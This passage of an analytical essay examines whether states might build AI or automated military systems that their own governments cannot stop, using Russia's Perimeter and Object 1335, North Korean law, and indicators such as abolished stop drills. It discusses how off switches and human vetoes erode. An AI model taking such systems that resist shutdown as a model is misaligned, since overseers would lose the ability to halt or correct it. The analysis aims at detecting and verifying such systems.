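The same Modern War Institute article raises the possibility that American missile defences, such as the planned Golden Dome, will lead rivals to see automation as necessary. The connection is indirect, because automation does not help a warhead get past an interceptor. Automation would matter mainly to a state that expected to have few missiles left after an enemy first strike and wanted to be certain of launching them all.

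Short warning times also make automation more attractive. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, estimates that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response. Hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut this to less than ten. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, while American officials worried more about false alarms. China was investing in AI decision support partly for this reason. That gives Beijing a motive to automate its warning systems, which is very different from automating a launch.

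Finally, a government may automate because it believes a rival already has, and that belief can easily be wrong. In the 1950s, Americans feared a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but neither existed. Soviet leaders made a similar mistake with VRYAN, a computer program meant to warn them when the United States was close to decisive superiority. Horowitz and colleagues explain that intelligence officers tended to enter information that matched what the leaders already believed, so the program's results reinforced their fears.

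A rival's dead hand is a poor reason for a state to build its own, because it threatens only a country that attacks first. A state has a better reason if the rival uses automated threats to seize territory, as Russia does in Schwartz and Horowitz's Estonia scenario.

### Where the experts disagree

Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to automate the use of nuclear weapons, though some may be tempted. Their surveys measured how people react to an automated threat, not how likely governments are to make one. None of the experts discussed here gives a probability, and Horowitz writes that there is too little evidence for an empirical assessment. He also co-wrote the 2019 study, so agreement among these three works is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent ones would be.

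The AI Frontiers commentator is more confident that no government will let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, arguing that political leaders trust their own judgement too much to give up such an important decision. Militaries also have little need for AI's speed in a nuclear war, because they have usually chosen large, fixed targets in advance. The commentator also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, which found none about nuclear decisions.

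These are good reasons to doubt that a secure leader would automate a launch, but they are less convincing for a leader who expects to be dead when the decision has to be made. Belyakov's memorandum also shows that at least one senior Soviet official wanted a fully automatic system. A military would be unlikely to reveal its most secret nuclear project in a published request.

At the other extreme, *Beyond Belief* (Hill and Gerras, 2024) argues that "empowered military AI", which makes lethal decisions independently, is inevitable. Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, want the United States to lead in developing it, partly to negotiate limits from a position of strength. They think people will be too slow for future wars. They quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, who accepted human supervision but warned that "if you try to intervene you are going to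 lose".

Hill and Gerras expect Russia and China to push ahead because both countries have shrinking working-age populations, and both regimes fear their own armies and fear falling behind the United States. But these are mostly reasons to replace soldiers with machines. A shortage of recruits, for example, gives a country no reason to give up the ability to recall its drones. Kendall's warning is more relevant, because a commander who believes it might keep an off switch but never dare to use it.

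The technology may also be less ready than Hill and Gerras suggest. An article in Military Strategy Magazine cites experiments at Hill and Gerras's own college as a reason to doubt that language models can yet be trusted to make military staff decisions by themselves. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when enthusiasm is high enough for armies to deploy a system that still has reliability problems. Faster progress might solve those problems sooner, while slower progress might persuade armies to wait.

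Analysts disagree most sharply about autocrats. The AI Frontiers commentator thinks they are even less likely than elected leaders to delegate to machines, and points out that only the chairman of China's Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. Horowitz, like Hill and Gerras, thinks autocrats have more reason to automate, because machines reduce their dependence on soldiers who might turn against them.

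Both can be right, because deciding to give an order and carrying it out are separate tasks. An autocrat could replace unreliable missile crews with software and still make every decision himself. This would give him more control, and the system could stay at degree 1 or 2. He would have to delegate the decision only if he wanted retaliation after his death.

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that AI will have a uniform effect on deterrence. Autonomy may make a threat more credible, but deterrence also requires reassurance, meaning that the rival must believe it will be safe if it complies. A rival that thinks the machine might fire even if it complies has less reason to comply. A War on the Rocks article on brinkmanship goes further and argues that the risks of leaving "something to chance" with AI outweigh any likely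 bargaining benefit. If they are right, a government that studies the idea carefully should usually reject it.

### One decision or many small ones?

A state could give up its off switch for AI systems through a single decision or through a series of precautions whose combined effect nobody reviews. The evidence suggests the second is more likely, at least up to degree 3.

A proposal for an unstoppable system invites objections because its purpose is obvious. Soviet planners saw the danger in the automatic version of Perimeter and required a human order instead. A backup generator or a spare copy of a model doesn't prompt the same objections. Officials can approve each for good reasons, and whoever approves the generator may never hear about the spare copy.

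Suppose a ministry allows any protective measure that cuts the chance of a stop order working by less than 5%. Over several years it approves eight measures that each cut the chance by 3%. Together they reduce it from 100% to about 78%, although no official has broken the rule or decided that a 22% risk of failure was acceptable.

Some of these measures, including on-site power and failover software, are already in use. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that "self-healing" networks could repair military communications after an attack. These networks would help leaders stay in contact with their forces, but they might also restore a link that their owner had cut on purpose.

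Complex systems can also fail in ways that nobody chose. In 2007, a software fault caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line. Horowitz and colleagues cite this as an example of the bugs in complex software, and warn that automation can increase "tight coupling", in which one action directly causes another and leaves people little time to intervene. The Modern War Institute counts more than 250 separate systems in American nuclear command, with varying levels of automation. Someone who approves a change to one will have trouble foreseeing its effect on all the others.

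Decisions about war may be changing in the same gradual way. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces studies on the prospect of AI becoming part of decisions to use force. A leader might come to rely on such systems without ever deciding to delegate anything to them.

The public record may understate deliberate projects, because a state can keep a dead hand secret, as the Soviet Union did. But systems that gradually become harder to stop are also easy to miss, because the government itself may not know how hard stopping them would be.

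The cumulative route probably can't produce degree 4 by itself. A system with generators and spare copies will retaliate for a leader's death only if someone deliberately writes that rule and connects it to weapons.

Once a government has chosen a degree 4 system, small changes could remove the human veto. A faster system might leave the duty officer one minute to object instead of ten, a budget cut might leave one officer on duty instead of three, and after years of reliable warnings, that officer might get used to accepting them. A government that would never approve a degree 5 system could still end up with one this way.

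## What signs would show that a state is doing this?

The clearest sign would be a government dismantling its own means of stopping a system, for example by cancelling the drills in which staff practise shutting it down. Outsiders rarely see such steps. They mostly see tunnels, generators and cables, which governments also use for systems they can stop at any time.

An indicator is an observable fact that is more likely if a state is building an owner-resistant system than if it isn't. Bunkers are weak indicators because most states that fear air raids build them. An observer judging any sign has to ask how often a state that isn't building such a system would show it too.

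### Where to look

| Group | What an observer would see | Who could see it | Innocent explanation | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine and law | A law ordering an automatic response to an attack | Anyone, if the state publishes it | Officers, not machines, must act without asking | 4 or 5 |
| Official threats | Leaders say that nobody could call off retaliation | Anyone | Bluff | 4 or 5 |
| Procurement, construction and power | Buried or duplicate sites with their own generators | Satellite companies, suppliers, journalists | Protection against bombs and power cuts | 1 |
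| Procurement, construction and power | A contract that forbids remote deactivation | Contractors, auditors, courts | Keeping the supplier and hackers out | 2, or higher if it also binds the ministry |
| System design and testing | The rule for lost contact changes from hold to proceed | Engineers, or an enemy who captures the equipment | Heavy jamming | 3 |
| System design and testing | A test runs from sensor to attack without anyone's approval | Test staff, foreign intelligence | The testers simulated the approval | 5 |
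| Training and exercises | Stop drills disappear from the schedule | Staff, allies who take part, spies | Budget cuts, or a new drill elsewhere | 3 to 5 |
| Personnel | A post with a veto is abolished or left empty | Staff, budget committees, spies | Someone else now holds the veto | 5 |
| Diplomacy | A state rejects any wording on deactivation | Other delegations | Distrust of inspectors | Weak sign of any degree |

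Laws and threats are the easiest signs to see, but they are also among the easiest to misread. Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets North Korea's 2022 law on automatic retaliation as a message to South Korea and the United States that killing Kim Jong Un would not disarm his country. The two allies have simulated a decapitation strike in joint exercises. The law doesn't specify whether a machine or an officer would respond. Analyst Ankit Panda, quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, thought a senior official might be designated to authorise a retaliatory strike.

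North Korea's 2026 constitution fits Panda's reading. Bulin reports in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* that South Korean intelligence told parliament that Article 89 lets Kim delegate the use of nuclear weapons to the nuclear forces command, whose members he appoints. Pyongyang published the full text in November, and Reddy (2026) found in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* that it matched earlier reports of Kim's greater authority. A government that had given the launch decision to a machine would have less need to settle which people could make it in the leader's place. An analyst who treated the May news reports, such as ARY News's, as a new sign would have counted the wording of the 2022 law twice.

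Design changes are easier to detect in some weapons than in others. An army can learn what an enemy drone does when it loses contact with its operator by jamming it and watching, or by examining one it has shot down. No rival can safely test a retaliation system this way, because it would have to kill the other state's leaders to find out whether the system acts without them.

Observers can notice that a drill has stopped only if they knew it used to take place, so allies who have taken part in the exercises and auditors who see several years of budgets have an advantage. Similarly, satellite images can't show that a post has been abolished, but a staff list, a budget line or a former officer's complaint might.

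Diplomatic positions, such as the UN votes on nuclear command, are weak evidence, and an accident would be more informative. If a state admits that its system is attacking a neighbour's hospitals and the attacks continue for days, the state is either unwilling or unable to stop them.

### Resilience or loss of control?

Most protective measures have an ordinary version and a version that endangers the owner's control. Often, a small change is enough to turn the first into the second.

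| Purpose | Ordinary resilience | Sign that the owner is losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Survive a power cut | Generators on site | Nobody on the ministry's staff may turn them off |
| Survive the loss of a site | A duplicate site | The duplicate starts up after a deliberate shutdown |
| Work through jamming | Backup radios and cables | The system proceeds when all of them fail |
| Resist forged orders | Stop orders need a valid signature | The software no longer accepts stop orders |
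| Survive the loss of officers | Trained deputies for every post | The post with the veto disappears |
| Keep the supplier out | The ministry holds the only model files | The contract also forbids the ministry to deactivate the model remotely |

Suppose a foreign intelligence service is watching the government with the four cyber-defence sites. It can count the buildings and generators in satellite images and estimate from customs records how many chips arrived. But this evidence would look the same whether one signed order could halt all four sites or nothing could. To find out which is true, the service would need the operating manual or someone who has read it.

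### How far one sign should move an estimate

Some signs can be much stronger evidence than others, and a hardened site is weak evidence if many states that aren't building an owner-resistant system also have one. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 1,000 states in a similar position are building such a system, so an observer's initial estimate for any one of them is 2%. If 90% of those 20 states and 60% of the other 980 have a hardened site, then 606 states have one, and 18 of them are building the system. Finding a hardened site would therefore raise the observer's estimate only to about 3%.

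Next he learns that the state has abolished its stop drills. If half of the true cases do this but only 2% of the others do, 9 true cases and about 12 others remain, so his estimate rises to about 43%. Abolishing the drills is far better evidence than building the site, even though the site cost billions and the drills may have cost almost nothing, because innocent states rarely abolish their drills.

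| What the observer knows or assumes | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2% |
| Hardened site | 3% |
| Hardened site, and stop drills continue | 1.5% |
| Hardened site, and stop drills abolished | 43% |
| The same, but 5% of innocent states with hardened sites also abolish drills | 23% |
| Hardened site and drills abolished, starting from 0.5% | 16% |
| Hardened site and drills abolished, starting from 10% | 81% |

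The 43% estimate assumes that the two signs are independent, but they may not be. A ministry short of money might first cancel drills at a remote bunker, where they are expensive to hold. If that raised the share of innocent states that abolish drills from 2% to 5%, the estimate would fall to 23%. The starting figure matters even more. Nobody has a record of past cases from which to calculate it, so two careful analysts could reach 16% and 81% from the same evidence.

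Hearing nothing about the drills should change the estimate very little. If outsiders notice only one in ten cases where a state abolishes its drills, hearing no reports lowers the estimate from 3% to about 2.8%. Good evidence that the drills are continuing would halve the 3% estimate.

### The investigation of Object 1335

Outsiders have had a rare chance to see how much they can learn from such evidence at a Russian command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the northern Urals. In September 2026, the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch, The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group founded by Khodorkovsky, published a joint investigation of the site, known as Object 1335. The command post lies under more than 1,000 feet of granite, according to Mint's *Russian president Putin’s secret nuclear command bunker amid tensions with West*.

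In 2024, Danwatch copied more than two million documents from a public database of Russian military purchases. The authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access, so its journalists used computer scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus. They found thousands of orders for Object 1335, beginning in 2018. Dima (2026), in *Rusia ar moderniza un buncăr nuclear secret din Urali*, reports that the orders included toilets, taps and reflective vests, as well as safes, electromagnetic locks and electrical equipment designed to survive explosions and earthquakes.

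According to The Insider, the investigators compared these records with satellite images and with photographs that Russian soldiers had posted. They also interviewed former soldiers from the base. One said the tunnels were long enough for buses to run inside.

| Finding | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| About 22,000 tonnes of steel, 56,000 tonnes of cement and 600 km of cable | Construction on a very large scale | What the rooms are for |
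| At least 24 chambers, with main and emergency exits about 2.5 km apart | A complex that is hard to block with one strike | Who works there and what they may decide |
| Heaps of excavated rock, a new road and new entrances | Workers really did dig | What they installed |
| Filters against chemical, biological and radioactive contamination | Preparation for a long stay during a war | Whether the people inside have a veto |
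| Cooling equipment with a capacity of about 5 megawatts | A lot of equipment that gives off heat | Whether it is for computing, radio or something else |

Together, the documents and images make a strong case that Russia greatly expanded the site, with purchases peaking in 2020 and 2021. Each is weaker alone. An order for steel doesn't show that the steel reached the mountain, since contractors can divert or steal it, and satellite images of rock heaps show that someone dug but not for which project. Adevărul's *Sub un munte din Urali, Putin și-a construit ultima linie de apărare* recalls that President Vladimir Putin himself said in 2020 that an "absolutely secure" centre for controlling the nuclear forces was nearly finished.

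Dozens of articles soon repeated the findings without independently confirming them. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives Secret Nuclear Bunker Built to Launch Retaliatory Strike* gives 22,000 tons of steel and Mint gives 24,000, apparently because Mint uses the smaller American ton. The count of ventilation units also varies, from 160 to 182, but all of these figures come from the same investigation.

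### What steel and cement can't show about automation

The cooling equipment is the closest thing to physical evidence of automation. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports that the military bought it in 2019 and that the journalists think it might remove heat from communications, computing and electrical equipment. At full load, 5 megawatts would be enough for perhaps a few thousand AI chips. But Soviet engineers ran Perimeter on early-1980s computers, so a program that decides whether to retaliate might need hardly any cooling. Transmitters and ventilation motors also produce heat. The purchase is roughly as likely with an automatic system as without one, so it barely changes the estimate.

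Experts interpreted the same evidence differently. In tv3.lt's *Itin slaptas Putino objektas*, Jeffrey Lewis of Stanford University says the simplest explanation is that Russia is probably bringing Dead Hand back into operation. Tom Røseth of the Norwegian Defence University College sees mainly an effort to protect the site against every kind of attack. The two views are compatible because a state could protect an old system without changing who decides.

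Podvig, who rejects the idea that the site was revived, published a translated chronology from a poster that the Dossier Center had found. It dates the first proposals to 1975–1980, tests of how well radio signals pass through the rock to 1981, and the start of construction to 1982, and it describes work that "continues to the present day". Danwatch had written that analysts believed the site had been dormant for decades. Steady work at a site that never closed needs much less explanation than a revival, which would need a special reason, perhaps a new fear of a decapitation strike.

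Podvig also thinks the automatic mode that the developer Khalin claims for the modernised system was technically possible in the 1980s. Even proof that Russia has this capability would therefore not show a change in policy, because the Soviet Union seems to have had it and left it switched off. Object 1335 is only one of many reserve command posts, some of them in aircraft, and the others may follow different rules.

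Some of the coverage went well beyond the investigation. The Ukrainian broadcaster TSN opened its report by saying that Russia can now retaliate automatically, though it later explained that the investigation doesn't claim the system is always in that mode. A day after the investigation appeared, the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta wrote, without giving evidence, that AI-based software decides whether to launch Perimeter's command rockets. It also described a timer that starts retaliation unless the leaders cancel it, a design that Soviet planners rejected. The article could be advertising or a careless reuse of old legends.

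### Did Russia want people to find it?

Some experts think Russia's Defence Ministry made its orders public so that the West would notice, according to iDNES.cz's *Objekt 1335. Rusové obnovili bunkr soudného dne*. That would make sense for deterrence, because a rival is more likely to believe records it had to find for itself than a speech.

The other documents in the database suggest carelessness instead. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Vast Nuclear Modernization Exposed in 'Unprecedented' Security Breach* describes an earlier investigation of the same records, which found alarm settings, sensor positions and power networks in the files on other missile bases, along with board games for the soldiers and a sign about shoe care. Philip Ingram, a former British intelligence officer, says that such plans could help an attacker find a weak point. A ministry that wanted to look invulnerable would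 be unlikely to publish them. It could still have left the Urals orders visible on purpose, but nothing in the records shows that.

Finding buried sites through procurement records may not work for much longer. Meduza's *behind closed blast doors* (2025) reports that Russia tightened its rules on military procurement data in December 2020 and created a closed database for approved contractors. Officials were still attaching sensitive plans to public tenders in mid-2024. But each investigation that makes the news gives them another reason to stop, so there may be far fewer public documents about the next buried site.

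### What outsiders can't see

The difference between degree 4 and degree 5 may be a single line of code that makes the system wait for an officer's approval. Deleting it requires no trucks, steel or new staff. The officer can stay in the bunker, the drills can continue, and satellite images of the mountain will look the same. A government could also make the change in the last week before a war, after years of accurate reports that it kept people in charge.

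A state that wants deterrence has to announce that its AI system is hard to switch off, but a state that is bluffing would make the same announcement. Suppose outsiders think there is a 2% chance that a state has such a system. If half of the states that have one announce it, and one in ten of the others falsely claim to have one, an announcement raises that estimate to only about 9%. A state that only wants resilience can stay silent, so outsiders will tend to hear less about real systems of that kind than about claimed deterrents that may not exist.

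Claims that are risky to make deserve more weight. A government takes a real risk if it shows a rival its sensors, and a former official who reveals a secret system may go to prison.

### How warning lists go wrong

Intelligence services have long used lists of signs that an enemy is preparing to attack, and those lists have failed in ways that would also affect this one. Before the war of October 1973, Egypt repeatedly called up reservists and sent them home. Israel mobilised at considerable expense in May, and no attack came. Israeli intelligence saw Egyptian troops gather at the Suez Canal that autumn but mostly took the build-up for another exercise. A state that regularly changes its loss-of-contact rules during exercises could get observers used to the change in the same way.

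The people who collect the signs can also distort them, as happened with the Soviet VRYAN program. In the early 1980s the KGB asked its officers abroad to watch for preparations for a nuclear attack, such as lights on late in government offices and unusual blood collections. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for Britain, many of these officers thought the fear was exaggerated but sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them. Analysts asked to look for dead hands would probably report many ordinary bunkers as evidence of them.

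Analysts sometimes dismiss the innocent explanation for a purchase too quickly. In 2002 American intelligence agencies cited Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes as evidence that it was making centrifuges to enrich uranium. Iraq wanted the tubes for artillery rockets, as some government experts had argued at the time. Chips and cooling equipment have far more innocent uses than those tubes did.

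A list of signs for owner-resistant AI also can't be tested. No state is publicly known to have built a degree 5 AI system, so the percentages attached to each sign are judgements that no past cases can correct. An analyst can decide in advance which observations would lower the estimated probability that a state is building one, such as a stop drill held in front of foreign visitors. Otherwise the analyst is likely to treat every new fact as a reason to raise it.

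### Could inspectors check?

Researchers have worked out ways to verify agreements on AI, but mostly to catch states that train forbidden models or hide data centres. In *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), Wasil and colleagues compare ten methods. Some, such as satellite imagery, energy monitoring and whistleblowers, need little or no cooperation from the suspected state, while others require on-site inspectors or special features in the chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposes that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, so that inspectors can later check how the developer trained it.

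These methods work best when the forbidden activity needs a huge number of chips for months. A retaliation system might need far fewer, because it could run a model someone else already trained, or a few hundred written rules on an ordinary computer. An inspector could count every advanced chip in the country and still miss it.

Inspectors could ask for a demonstration in which they choose a random hour, watch an official give the stop order, and check that every declared site shuts down and stays off. A state that wants to reassure its neighbours can do this without handing over its source code. The demonstration would show only that the off switch worked on that day, in peacetime, at the declared sites. To learn what the system does when it loses contact with the capital, inspectors would also have to cut the link and watch.

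The second test would be more valuable, but few governments would allow it because it would show outsiders how to cut the link and how long the system takes to react. An enemy would most like to know exactly that. A state would almost certainly refuse the test for a nuclear command system. It might agree more easily for a cyber-defence system that protects hospitals, especially if neighbouring countries feared that the system could also attack them.

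### Signs observed by November 2026

The table covers what was public by late November 2026. "None public" doesn't mean that no state has done it, because only insiders would see most of the signs in those rows.

| Indicator | Observed? | Case and date | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law ordering an automatic response | Yes | North Korea, September 2022 | Degree 4 or 5, depending on what "automatically" means |
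| Legal power to delegate nuclear use to a command staff | Reported | North Korea, March 2026 | Degree 4, with people deciding |
| Official reminder of a dead hand | Yes | Russia, 2025 | Degree 4; may be partly bluff |
| Developer's claim of an automatic mode | Yes, unconfirmed | Russia, 2026 | Degree 5 as a capability, not as a policy |
| Expansion of a buried command post | Yes | Object 1335, 2018–2024 | Degree 1; fits every higher degree too |
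| Plan to disperse or bury AI data centres | Under consideration | United Arab Emirates, 2026 | Degree 1 |
| Supplier unable to stop a military model | Yes | Pentagon's use of Claude, court ruling of August 2026 | Degree 2 |
| Weapons able to proceed after losing contact | Yes; settings in use unclear | Drones in Ukraine, reported in 2026 | Degree 3 |
| Doctrine expecting fully autonomous systems | Yes, as a forecast | United States, April 2026 | Weak sign of degree 3 |
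| Refusal to support a UN demand for human control of nuclear command | Yes | All nuclear weapons states, December 2025 | Weak sign of any degree |
| Contract that forbids the state itself to deactivate a system remotely | None public | – | Would support degree 3 or higher |
| Stop drills abolished | None public | – | Would support degrees 3 to 5 |
| Veto post abolished in an automated retaliation system | None public | – | Would support degree 5 |
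| Full test of AI retaliation without human approval | None public | – | Would support degree 5 |
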